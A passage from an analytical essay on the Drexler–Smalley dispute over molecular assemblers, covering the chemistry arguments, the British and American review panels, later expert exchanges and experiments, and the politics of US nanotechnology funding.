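Smalley began by apologising for any offence. He then argued that the finger problem was even worse for molecules than for single atoms, because each molecule has several atoms to control. In the next paragraph he agreed that a device using something like enzymes or ribosomes could do precise chemistry.

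These two statements are inconsistent. Enzymes handle molecules of many atoms without a separate finger for each atom, so if the extended argument were sound, it would rule out enzymes too. Smalley had given up the general objection by accepting enzymes, although he never acknowledged it.

Smalley had also misread Drexler's comparison of assemblers to enzymes. Drexler had said that assemblers, like enzymes, have no fingers, but Smalley took him to be proposing that assemblers would *use* enzymes. Much of his letter follows from this misreading. He asked where the robot would get its enzymes, whether there was a living cell inside it, and how it would detect when an enzyme was damaged and needed replacing.

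The misreading still led Smalley to a serious question. In biological chemistry, water helps proteins fold into exact shapes and steadies electrical charges during reactions. If an assembler's tools need water, they cannot build anything that is unstable in it, and Smalley listed silicon, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium among the materials that living things cannot make. Tools that work dry would need something else to perform water's functions, and Smalley asked Drexler to "tell us about this new chemistry".

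Smalley overstated how new a chemistry without water would have to be. Industry already made silicon crystals and grew diamond films without it. He was also wrong that the known enzymes need water. As the Foresight Institute pointed out afterwards, A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov had already reported in 1984 that many enzymes can work in organic solvents without water, and a few can act on vapours with no liquid.

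But an enzyme that works in a dry solvent is not a tool for building silicon or diamond. Nobody in 2003 had a dry chemistry that could match enzymes at picking out one site among many and doing one thing there, across a wide range of reactions, so Smalley was entitled to ask where such a chemistry would come from.

### Drexler turns to the factory

Drexler replied by describing his nanofactory, which would contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He said Smalley's questions went beyond chemistry into systems engineering, where engineers use noise margins and spare components to handle errors and breakdowns.

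This was a fair answer to the questions about cells and damaged enzymes, because it corrected the misreading behind them, but a poor answer to the question about dry chemistry. Drexler did address that question, writing that groups of atoms fixed next to the reacting ones could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst, and that the machine would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He expected "suitably chosen reactants", which he did not name, to allow a million or more reactions a second, as reliable as the switching in a computer. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis and said the book had survived ten years of scrutiny, though few people had examined it closely.

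Drexler had better material than he used in his letters. The feature included a picture of the carbon-placing reaction, with a caption describing the twist and the pull, but neither man discussed it in his letters. According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler had covered enzymes in dry solvents in a 1994 review article, but he left that out too and moved on to national strategy. A reader who hadn't read *Nanosystems* would have had little reason to think that he could answer the chemical question.

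### "A very, very short list"

Smalley's closing letter is the rudest of the four and contains his best argument. He accused Drexler of leaving the room where they had been talking about "real chemistry" to live in a "pretend world" where atoms go wherever a computer sends them. He also repeated a joke from his 2001 article, that pushing a boy and a girl together will not make them fall in love.

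The joke illustrates a real difficulty. In a reaction that involves ten atoms, it takes thirty numbers to specify where they all are. Six of these give only the position and orientation of the whole group, and the other 24 describe how the atoms sit relative to one another. An arm that holds one piece rigidly against another controls six of those 24. The other 18 depend on the forces between the atoms, and Smalley expected that the result would usually be the wrong reaction.

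Drexler had already replied that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can change the conditions or choose something else to build. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of conditions and targets would work reliably.

This claim is much weaker than "never", and much better. It allows that some mechanical reactions might work and raises the question of how many. In defence of the field, the Foresight Institute listed four samples of Merkle's publications on mechanosynthesis. Three were theoretical studies of particular reactions or tools, one for removing hydrogen atoms and two for building on diamond. The four were only samples, but a sceptical chemist would hardly have thought they refuted Smalley's point.

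Working "reliably" here requires a much lower error rate than chemists usually need. They are usually delighted with a reaction that gives the right product 99% of the time, but a hundred such steps in a row would all succeed only 37% of the time, and a thousand only about four times in 100,000. An even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake requires an error rate below about seven in ten million per step. These errors are in addition to the misses caused by heat, since an arm can be exactly on target and still set off the wrong reaction.

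We can estimate what this requires with transition-state theory, the standard account of reaction rates that Drexler himself mentioned. Each reaction has an energy barrier to get over. If the wrong reaction's barrier is higher than the right one's by ΔE, and the two are otherwise similar, then

wrong reactions ÷ right reactions ≈ e^(−ΔE/RT)

where T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. At room temperature, every extra 5.7 kilojoules per mole makes the wrong reaction ten times rarer. An error rate of one in a million needs a gap of about 34 kilojoules per mole, roughly a tenth of the energy that it takes to break a bond between two carbon atoms. That is not an outlandish demand, and some reactions may well meet it.

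But someone has to calculate the gap for every competing reaction at every step, including reactions with the tool and with nearby parts of the machine. Small errors matter a lot. If the computed gap is 17 kilojoules too wide, a predicted error rate of one in a million is actually one in a thousand. Drexler's habit of leaving large margins would help, but each wider margin would also rule out some reactions.

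Even so, a short list of reactions might be enough. The ribosome uses about twenty standard building blocks and joins them with essentially one kind of bond, yet this allows around 10¹³⁰ different chains of a hundred blocks, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A nanofactory might get by with a few dozen reactions if they were enough to build its products, reload its tools and make the parts for new tools. So the length of the list matters less than whether it covers all three tasks. The exchange ended without Drexler making this point.

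Smalley then took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy to mean that he must "implicitly concur" that the idea could not work. But Drexler had sketched a strategy in the preceding letter. Chemists would build molecular machines in solution, use them to gain limited control over where reactions happen, and use that control to build better machines. Smalley could reasonably have called this too vague to count, but it was not reasonable to call it agreement. Drexler had made the same sort of mistake in July, when he took an unanswered letter for a retraction.

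Smalley's letter ends by describing a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren in the Houston area. He read thirty of their essays and found that nearly half assumed self-copying robots were possible, and that most of the writers were worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Whether Drexler was right to raise such fears is a separate question from whether the chemistry would work. It was also odd to complain about a "self-replicating mechanical nanobot" when Drexler had just said that his factories would not contain any.

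Drexler was right on the narrow matter of fingers, and Smalley had more or less admitted it in his first reply. But the Foresight Institute went too far when it announced that Smalley had conceded "the central scientific issue". He had conceded that something like an enzyme can do precise chemistry, which no chemist doubts, but not that a dry machine can.

### What could have changed their minds?

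Smalley had more or less said what he wanted to see. Drexler could have picked one small component, such as the tip of a tool, and published a complete recipe for it. The recipe would have given the starting molecules, every reaction in order, the competing reactions and error rate at each step, and a way to reload the tools afterwards. A laboratory could then have tried two or three of the steps many times and counted the failures. This would have made the list longer, though it would not have shown that a nanofactory was possible. By his last letter, Smalley was resting much of his case on how short the list was.

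Smalley had the harder job, because a claim that something can never work has to cover every possible tool and reaction. He could have offered a proof that, without a liquid, no tool small enough to fit can favour one reaction over another by more than a certain amount, but he offered no proof of this kind. Garfinkel had raised this problem in 1990, pointing out that if he persuaded Drexler that one arrangement of atoms was faulty, Drexler could always propose another.

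Drexler could have made that job easier by naming his reactions in advance, which would have given critics something definite to test. If he had named ten and careful calculations had shown that nine usually went wrong, he would have had good reason to be less confident, even without a general proof.

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in April and again in his December reply. Smalley did not respond to the request in his letters. A writer in The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, argued that if Smalley thought Drexler's ideas were fantasies, he should welcome the chance to disprove them. That challenge is reasonable because Smalley had said "never" in public, though a busy chemist may not want to spend months on an idea he considers hopeless.

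### Did they lack a common standard?

Bueno thinks the argument could not have been settled because the two positions were *incommensurable*, a term philosophers of science use for rival views that share no standard for judging between them. Drexler, as an engineer, wanted to show on paper that known physics allows a device, while Smalley, as a chemist, wanted effects that people can produce and control in a laboratory. On Bueno's account, they disagreed about which theories applied, what an assembler was and which methods could show that one was possible, so any verdict would have assumed something that one side denied.

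He is right about the methods. Drexler thought that a design consistent with physics was enough to establish possibility, and Smalley did not. But both men accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, that a machine cannot hold every atom with its own finger, and that the wrong conditions give the wrong product. Engineers and chemists use the same quantum mechanics to work out whether a given tool would leave a carbon atom in the right place. Drexler and Danheiser had apparently settled such a question in one telephone call. Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, notes that Drexler and his opponents both took inspiration from living systems and described them as machines, though they understood this very differently.

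Bueno also relies too much on Smalley's reading of the letters. He repeats the mistaken claim that Drexler had proposed using enzymes and ribosomes. He writes that Drexler denied any role for strictly chemical processes, but Drexler discussed catalysis, solvents and side reactions in his reply, if only in general terms. He also says Drexler demanded perfect control, but Drexler wrote about error rates and spare parts.

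Bueno proposes to resolve the dispute by starting from instruments. He argues that both sides agree nobody could build an assembler without suitable microscopes, and that this shared ground favours Smalley's demand for detectable results. The letters give little evidence of this agreement. Drexler suggests building the early machines by self-assembly "and perhaps scanning probes", and Smalley does not mention microscopes. Even if they did agree, Bueno's conclusion would not follow, because people may need an instrument to build something without needing its results to judge whether physics allows it. Bueno's standard would also imply that Tsiolkovsky could not have shown that rockets could reach space.

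### How magazines made it a contest

In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) put more of the blame on the press. They coined the term *para-scientific media* for publications close to the scientific journals that also try to reach people outside the field. They argue that Drexler and Smalley used *Chemical & Engineering News* for *boundary work*, the sociologists' term for efforts to mark some people or claims as outside science, and that the magazine used the two men to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing views. In their view, the resulting controversy drew audiences and influenced policy and research.

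The feature's editors called it a "Point-Counterpoint" and asked a yes-or-no question, whether assemblers were "physically possible". That left little room for someone who thought physics allowed a few mechanical reactions, doubted that the diamond factory was possible and had no idea when any of it might be built.

Other publications had already made the same distinction. MIT Technology Review had told readers that Smalley's views were not "ravings from the latest trendy 'futurist'". The headline of Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* (2003) had named the two camps three months before the December feature. In a blog post, *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a trade journalist admitted that his publication had raised Smalley "to the rank of the gods". When the *New York Times* described the debate as being about whether anyone could build a nanobot, Drexler protested in a letter, reprinted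 in KurzweilAI's *Nanobots, Real or Imagined* (2003), that this ignored the central issue of molecular manufacturing.

The press encouraged the quarrel, but both men were already having it and took part willingly. Drexler sent his first open letter to journalists as well as to Smalley, and he came up with the phrase "Smalley fingers". Smalley chose to write that such robots were "simply not possible in our world" and to bring up the children.

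The main problem with the format was the order of the letters. Smalley made his strongest point in the last of the four, so Drexler had no chance to name his reactions or admit that he had few to name. The following month, the magazine printed readers' letters by Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues (2004, *Drexler and Smalley*) under the heading "Views from the gallery". The record lists eight correspondents, and Drexler is not among them.

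## Did slower and more expert reviews do better?

Two rivals exchanging letters in a magazine were unlikely to settle a question about surface chemistry. Between 2004 and 2015, others tried to assess molecular manufacturing more calmly. A British panel and an American panel each considered it as part of a much larger review of nanotechnology. Chris Phoenix and the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty argued about it in a long correspondence, which Jones published on his blog. Later, an analyst working for philanthropists interviewed five people who knew the subject well. Only Phoenix and Moriarty spent much time on the chemistry, and they made the most progress.

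### Two pages from the Royal Society

In 2003 Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology's effects on health, safety and the environment, and its social and ethical issues. A member of the working group complained in Physics World about constant scare stories and hoped the report would supply some common sense.

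Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, chaired the group. Its members included a philosopher, an environmental campaigner, a specialist in lung disease, and two experts on scanning probe microscopes, John Pethica and Mark Welland, who could have examined at least part of Drexler's case. The group's report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), runs to more than a hundred pages. It discusses molecular manufacturing in a paragraph on page 28 and briefly in an annex on page 109.

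GiveWell reprints both passages. In the first, the panel said it had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines were possible. In the annex, it described an assembler that picks atoms out of its surroundings, positions them one at a time and can make any object, including a copy of itself. This is roughly the machine Drexler described in 1986, without the exceptions he had noted. The panel then set out Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems but left out Drexler's replies, although it cited the letters containing them. Its only other sources on the subject were a paper by Phoenix and Drexler and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. It did not cite *Nanosystems*.

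The panel added two objections of its own, and calculations would have improved both. One was that bombardment by the surrounding gas or liquid would severely limit an assembler's accuracy. But the size of an arm's thermal jitter depends only on its temperature and stiffness, so an arm at the same temperature would shake just as much in a vacuum. For a diamond arm of the kind Drexler proposed, the typical displacement is about 0.02 nanometres, and the panel did not explain why that would be too much.

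Whitesides raised the other objection, doubting that an assembler could manage the energy absorbed and released as bonds break and form. Separating a kilogram of diamond into single atoms takes about 60 megajoules. If a nanofactory wasted that much energy making a kilogram in an hour, it would give off about 17 kilowatts of heat, as much as eight or nine electric kettles. The true figure could be several times higher, because the machine also has to reload its tools. That is a serious problem for a desktop machine, but running it ten times slower would cut the heat output to a tenth. On these figures, heat would limit the factory's speed and might raise its costs, but would not stop it from working.

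### No evidence for, or evidence against?

The panel said that it had seen no evidence that assemblers were possible, that most scientists believed they were impossible, and that making one was "well beyond the current state of knowledge". The first two claims are different but easy to confuse, and Drexler would have agreed with the third.

The panel noted that, as far as it knew, no funding agency had supported research on assemblers, and that there had been no experimental progress in about twenty years. "The reason is simple", it went on, and pointed to fundamental scientific difficulties. But the lack of funding it had just mentioned was a simpler explanation. A chemist who has tried a reaction fifty times under good conditions, and failed each time, has some evidence that it doesn't work, but the panel was closer to the position of a chemist who has never tried it and only lacks evidence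 that it does.

Suppose someone initially gives molecular manufacturing a 50% chance of being feasible. If many well-funded laboratories had worked on it for twenty years, the chance that they all got nowhere might have been 30% if the technology was feasible and nearly 100% if it was not. Their failure should then lower the estimate to about 23%. Without any funded laboratories, twenty years of no progress is almost as likely in either case, say 95% if the technology is feasible and 100% if it is not, and the estimate should fall only to 49%.

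The panel offered physical arguments against assemblers, and a good physical argument could have shown, without any experiments, that assemblers were impossible. But Smalley's finger problems do not apply to every reaction, and the objections about shaking and energy depend on numbers that the panel did not give.

The statement about the peer-reviewed literature is also narrower than it sounds. Drexler had published his original proposal in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the Japanese group that moved single silicon atoms had published its work the year before the panel reported. Neither paper describes a working self-copying robot, so the panel's statement is defensible. But a reader would not have learned from it that researchers had begun doing chemistry with a mechanical tip.

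### The American committee goes beyond its question

On 3 December 2003, two days after *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the Drexler–Smalley letters, a US law on nanotechnology research came into force. It required a review of the NNI every three years. The first review was to include a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a technically feasible way to make materials and devices.

Self-assembly is nearly the opposite of what Drexler wanted, because no arm puts the molecules in place. Heat knocks them about until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when water freezes. Even a bacterial ribosome, with some 55 proteins and several pieces of RNA, will put itself together in a test tube under the right conditions. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) could easily answer Congress, because manufacturers already used self-assembly for both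 materials and simple devices.

The committee also chose to consider a broader question, whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. It reasoned that simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a flawless product falls as the number of parts grows. To make anything very complex, a manufacturer has to restrict how the parts can move or remove defective ones along the way. A mechanical arm is one way to restrict their movement, so the committee had independently arrived at Drexler's subject.

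The committee had 23 members. James Williams, a metallurgist who specialised in titanium and nickel alloys, chaired it, and the others included physicists, chemists, an economist, a pastor and the founder of the X Prize for private spaceflight. They held a workshop on self-assembly in February 2005. Six of the 18 speakers were Drexler, Merkle, Phoenix or people from organisations that promoted molecular manufacturing. Don Eigler of IBM, known for moving single atoms with a microscope, also spoke. Smalley, Jones and Moriarty were not on the programme.

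Unlike the British panel, the committee cited *Nanosystems*. It also cited experiments. One group had used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Another, in Australia, had removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface to put phosphorus atoms at chosen sites. The committee concluded from work like this that there was no fundamental physical barrier to patterning a surface atom by atom, although these experiments were slow, difficult and very far from mass production.

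The committee was much less sure about molecular manufacturing itself. It found the proposals difficult to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It accepted that the arguments used established science, and compared them to Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and to studies of space elevators. Rockets have been reaching orbit since the 1950s, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison favors neither side of the debate. The committee judged that the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that such systems might eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations connected to the theoretical models.

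Drexler told GiveWell in 2014 that the review had found no fundamental problems with his analysis, which makes the review sound more favourable than it was. The committee named no flaw, but it did not rework any of his calculations in its chapter, so this is only weak evidence that they are right.

The committee also left Drexler's main claim unanswered. He had tried to calculate a lower bound on performance, and the committee replied that nobody could predict what would eventually be attainable. Both could be right. In 1903 nobody could have predicted how good rockets would become, but it was possible to calculate that a rocket could reach orbit. The committee should have said whether it accepted the lower bound and, if not, which step of the calculation it doubted.

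The committee was less careful about danger. Congress had asked it to consider whether standards or guidelines were needed for things including self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The committee declined to assess the more futuristic topics, calling this "premature and speculative at best", and said it would deal with real risks instead of perceived ones. But if it could not predict what the machines would be able to do, it could not know which risks were real.

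### Why did the panels sound so different?

GiveWell counts four pages on molecular manufacturing in the American review, but nearly half of that is notes. The argument takes up about two pages, not much more than the British panel gave it, so closer scrutiny alone doesn't explain the difference between the two reviews.

The two panels also drew on some of the same experts. Welland, from the British working group, was a consultant to the American committee. Whitesides, whose doubts the British panel had quoted, reviewed the American draft. Dowling and Welland spoke to the committee by telephone in March 2005, and the committee cited the British report in its chapter on responsible development.

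The question each panel was asked probably mattered more. The British panel had to tell a worried public which risks deserved concern, and firmly dismissing self-copying robots served that purpose. The American committee had to say whether a manufacturing method was feasible, which led more naturally to talk of research. The panels also had different machines in mind. The British panel assessed a robot that could make anything from whatever atoms were around it. That is much easier to dismiss than what the American committee described, which was something like a miniature scanning probe microscope, or an engineered ribosome that could build in two or three dimensions.

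The two groups also read different material. On this subject the British panel relied on the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley, while the American committee's notes list Drexler's technical work and omit the quarrel. People who first learn of an idea through a quarrel will probably think less of it than people who have heard its author explain it and answer questions.

The panels also gave different accounts of what most experts thought. The British panel said most of the scientific community considered the self-replicating robot impossible, while the American panel said most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it was too early to predict what molecular manufacturing systems could ultimately do. Both statements could be true, since they are about different machines, but neither panel cited a survey, and each may have been reporting the views of the people it knew.

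Drexler told GiveWell that leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington had first tried to prevent the American study and then pressed for a negative conclusion, and that the recommendation to fund research had disappeared from the executive summary. He is not a neutral witness, but if the pressure was as strong as he says, the committee mostly resisted it.

### Were two pages enough?

A defender of the panels could reply that two pages were generous. Anyone can propose a machine that nobody knows how to build, and a committee that examined every such proposal in depth would have no time for anything else. The NNI was spending about $1.1 billion a year on research already under way, and some of the new materials might be toxic, so it made sense to start there.

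This is a good argument for a short discussion, but not for a confident one. After an afternoon's reading, a panel can honestly report that it saw no reason to spend longer on a proposal. It needs to do more work before telling the public that the proposal faces fundamental scientific objections.

A panel could also choose which speculative proposals deserve a closer look by asking whether the argument relies on known physics, whether it is specific enough for someone to find a mistake in it, and whether we could learn much from a cheap experiment. The American committee accepted that Drexler's arguments relied on established science. The $2 million that Jones suggested for preliminary studies would have been less than 0.2% of one year's spending on the NNI. Without some process like this, panels can dismiss a proposal because there are no experiments, and funders can then refuse to pay for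 experiments because panels have dismissed it.

The supporters were partly responsible. The American committee complained that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to build it, and that the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. This complaint was fair, because a funder can't pay for an experiment that nobody has described. Freitas and Merkle had started to describe some, and Jones praised them for it in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines. He thought it a good sign that people could now criticise specific proposals, since this is how science usually makes progress.

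### Fifty-six pages about surfaces

The same post announced the latest part of the correspondence between Phoenix and Moriarty, which lasted from 2004 to 2005. Moriarty uses scanning probe microscopes to move atoms and molecules, so he knew firsthand what the proposed experiments would involve. According to the Foresight Institute's *Debate regarding mechanosynthesis feasibility*, Freitas joined in and Hal Finney added some comments. The exchange ran to 56 pages. Soft Machines recorded about 130 downloads at one stage, a far smaller readership than that of *Chemical & Engineering News*.

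Phoenix and Moriarty spent much of their time on how a surface behaves while someone tries to build on it. In Soft Machines, Jones explained why this matters, after Chris Peterson pointed out that software could already describe three-dimensional molecular structures. Jones agreed, but said the difficulty was building them. For that, a machine would need a few basic operations that it could repeat reliably, much as a computer program ultimately consists of simple instructions.

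One such operation might start with a surface capped with hydrogen atoms, which chemists often use to occupy bonds that would otherwise be free to react. The machine removes the cap at one site, fetches a building block from a store, bonds it there and, if necessary, caps the surface again. But before the block arrives, the uncapped atom may bond to a neighbour, rearranging the surface so that the next instruction no longer fits it. Whether this happens depends on the material and on which face of the crystal the machine is working on, so an operation that is reliable on one surface may be useless on another.

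Jones found that supporters tended to answer each difficulty with "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". He replied that every system they had to discard took them further from a machine that could make any chemically possible arrangement of atoms. This is a strong objection to the broad claim of 1986, but a much weaker one to the claim that some useful factory is possible, since a factory that could build only in diamond might still be worth having. The supporters could keep trying alternatives, but each failure should have made them claim less about what the machines could make.

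Moriarty reached much the same conclusion. In a 2011 interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Drexler had made "a careful and clever choice" of chemical system in *Nanosystems*, one that took account of how surfaces behave. But he could not see why anyone thought the scheme would extend to practically every element in the periodic table. In further excerpts that GiveWell reprints, he called chemistry driven purely by mechanical force "demonstrably valid" and said that Smalley had misunderstood important parts of it, but he did not believe that anyone could scale it up to make large objects from arbitrary materials.

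Smalley and Drexler had argued about whether a mechanical arm could do controlled chemistry. Moriarty accepted that it could, but disagreed with the supporters about which materials it would work on and how far it would scale. Experiments can address these narrower questions. GiveWell was unsure how much disagreement with Drexler remained, because Drexler had by then limited his claims to a few elements, such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

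### A sceptic gets the money

In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave Moriarty more than £1.5 million over five years for experiments on mechanosynthesis. The plan included testing some of Freitas and Merkle's proposals on diamond, starting with steps such as using a microscope tip to pull single hydrogen atoms off the surface. The arrangement was unusually good because Moriarty knew the technique, doubted the larger claims and had already spent months explaining his doubts to a supporter.

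The best-known result came from silicon instead. On one face of a silicon crystal, the surface atoms pair up, and each pair tilts like a seesaw. In 2011 Moriarty's group reported flipping a pair from one tilt to the other by pushing it with a microscope tip, at about 5 kelvin and without an electric current. This showed that mechanical force alone could switch chosen atoms between two stable positions. It was still far from manufacturing, because the tip only changed the angles of existing bonds and added nothing to the surface.

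The project did not produce a diamond structure built atom by atom. One group with five years of funding might easily fail at something that is possible but very hard, so the failure is only weak evidence about whether physics permits building in diamond. But it should make us somewhat less confident that doing so is a manageable next step. It is more informative than the twenty years without progress that the British panel had cited, because this time someone with the right equipment was being paid to try.

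### Five interviews

Nick Beckstead, a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, which advised donors on where to give, wrote the last and most modest of these assessments, GiveWell's 2015 overview. He wanted to know whether atomically precise manufacturing posed a risk of global catastrophe that philanthropists were neglecting. He interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, an MIT researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy on science. Beckstead disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford.

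Beckstead's overview was deliberately shallow. He did not try to judge the technical arguments himself, which he thought would take much more work, and he did not review the Drexler–Smalley letters thoroughly. His background reading included three audiobooks, one of them by Drexler. He reported that there was no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible in principle, and that he knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

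The people he interviewed generally found some form of it plausible. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone thought it appeared compatible with the known laws of physics and that the basic idea "has not been disproved", although many of Drexler's specific proposals might turn out to be wrong. He also suggested signs of progress to watch for, such as building in three dimensions, using a wider range of raw materials and making precise objects larger than a few tens of nanometres. Neither official panel had offered anything as useful for tracking the field.

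This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because other interviewees might have given Beckstead a different impression. Two of the five were advocates, and the two critics had taken the idea seriously enough to spend years arguing about it. Smalley had died in 2005, and Beckstead did not interview Whitesides or anyone else who thought the machines were impossible.

The interviewees could also agree that something was possible while disagreeing about whether it mattered. Jones wrote in 2008, in a passage GiveWell quotes, that nobody knew whether complex rigid machines could survive at the nanoscale. Even if they could, he thought their economic importance would be "virtually nil" if they worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures.

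Moriarty told the interviewers that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive summary of the criticisms. The best collection he could point to was still Jones's blog, which included Moriarty's own letters to Phoenix. He said the debate had not changed significantly in the ten years since he wrote them.

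## How did money, reputation and a contested word shape the argument?

The American committee had to go beyond its question because Congress had asked about molecular self-assembly, which chemists already knew worked. Six months before the final law, the House of Representatives had passed a bill with a better question, whether molecular *manufacturing* was feasible, but a trade group for nanotechnology companies then lobbied to have that question removed. By that time the government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on things called "nanotechnology", and many of the people who received the money did not want to be confused with Drexler.

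### One word for two fields

The word "nanotechnology" came from outside the debate. Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science suggested it in 1974, according to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003), and few people noticed until Drexler used it in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler defined it by its method, as building things with machines that put molecules in place.

The US government defined nanotechnology by size. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a chapter in a 2002 National Research Council review, reprints the definition that the White House budget office gave federal agencies. The definition covers research at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres on structures that have new properties because they are so small. The office needed it for bookkeeping, to decide which projects to count as nanotechnology.

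A molecular gear would count under both definitions, but most of what the second one covers is unrelated to the first. Drexler was fairly relaxed about this. In 2003 Howard Lovy, a trade journalist, asked him whether Intel's new chips, with features of 65 nanometres, were really nanotechnology. In remarks that the Foresight Institute reposted, Drexler said they were, and that people only needed to understand that the word was "being used in a new way". He and his allies already had another name for their own proposal, "molecular manufacturing", which Merkle had used as the title of an article in 1993. They relied on that term more as the broad meaning of nanotechnology took over.

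Researchers gained a lot from the broad meaning. A chemist who had spent years on fine particles could now present the work as part of a coming industrial revolution. Drexler (2004) complained in *Nanotechnology* that specialists from many fields had been able to "infuse unrelated research with the Feynman mystique". He also borrowed some of that mystique by calling his own proposal "the Feynman vision", although Feynman had suggested a different route and had not worked out a design for a factory.

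Agencies gained too, because they could raise their nanotechnology spending without new funding. Officials told the National Research Council's reviewers that 25 to 30% of the $140 million increase in 2002 came from reclassifying or reallocating existing research. For 2003, they said only two agencies' increases included new funding. Those two accounted for about $24 million of a proposed $105 million, so more than three quarters of the increase was money the agencies already had. Some of that money may have paid for a real change of direction, but a narrow definition would have left agencies much less room to report increases this way.

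Drexler's side also had something to gain. If the NNI was pursuing the revolution he had described, his supporters had a claim on its money. Even if it was not, the NNI would fund better microscopes and protein design, which his machines would need. But he faced a danger, because other people now had the experiments, the grants and the word "nanotechnology", and could tell the public that his version was not the real one. He accused the leaders of the "funding coalition" of doing that. He argued that they had stretched the word to cover almost anything small, then tried to narrow it to exclude its original meaning.

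### Who sold the programme to Congress?

Drexler reached Washington first, testifying in June 1992 at a Senate hearing on sustainable technology, where Al Gore, then a senator, received him enthusiastically. But the programme that followed was the work of Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research. *Will Small be Beautiful?*, by the historian Patrick McCray (2005), describes how Roco set out to strip the subject of its exaggerated claims, spent years building support among the agencies, and in March 1999 presented a plan for about $500 million to two of President Clinton's advisers. Smalley testified for the plan that June, telling the House that nanotechnology was small science and that the money would go to individual researchers instead of giant laboratories.

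Clinton announced the NNI at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. Its first budget was for fiscal year 2001, which began that October, so people date the launch to either 2000 or 2001. The sums below come from the White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), the National Research Council's chapter, AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) and the text of the final law.

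| Date | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Clinton's request for the first year | $497 million, up from $270 million |
| Fiscal year 2001 | Estimated spending | $464 million |
| Fiscal year 2002 | Estimated spending | $605 million |
| May 2003 | The House passes its bill | $2.4 billion over three years |
| December 2003 | President George W. Bush signs the Act | $3.7 billion over four years |

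The last two figures are authorisations, which permit spending. Congress still had to vote the money each year.

According to The New Atlantis, politicians thought they were buying Drexler's vision, and without it the government would "certainly" not have spent billions. Some evidence supports this. On the day the House passed the final bill, Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, spoke of moving from an age of miniaturisation "to an age of self-replication". Clinton's science adviser also promised manufactured objects that could repair themselves, a promise McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings.

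But "certainly" is too strong. McCray documents several ordinary reasons for the funding. Japan had pledged $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, and American politicians feared falling behind. The semiconductor industry lobbied for the programme, and Senator Trent Lott liked it because it might bring laboratories to Mississippi. McCray calls Drexler and his colleagues the vanguard of a wave that brought support for "more conventional and staid research programs", which seems about right. Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" exciting, and people with more modest plans used that excitement, along with other arguments, to win support.

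The programme's supporters wanted the public to expect a revolution but not to fear one. In April 2000, three months after Clinton's speech, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that self-copying machines might threaten humanity. At a Senate hearing the next month, a senator brought up the "hysteria and fear" about genetically modified food. If assemblers were impossible, the fear of self-copying machines had no basis, and supporters could keep promising the rest of the revolution.

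### The study that changed its name

Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican, and Mike Honda, a Democrat, introduced the House bill in February 2003. Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president, discussed molecular manufacturing in testimony to the House Science Committee while it was considering the subject. The version of the bill the committee sent to the full House, U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), has a section headed "Study on molecular manufacturing". The section would have required reviewers to examine the state of the technology, identify the main barriers, review the relevant research and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to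 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

The Senate passed the final version on 18 November and the House passed it two days later. The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) describes a study of "the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly". The drafters kept the House's phrase about making materials and devices "at the molecular scale", but they put self-assembly before it and dropped the whole list of tasks.

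At first some people took this for a blunder. Tim Harper and Paul Holister, consultants at Cientifica, assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers. Lovy answered in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003) that people who understood the subject had chosen the words carefully. In a later newsletter, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly*, the consultants attributed their first reading to "a combination of cynicism and naiveté".

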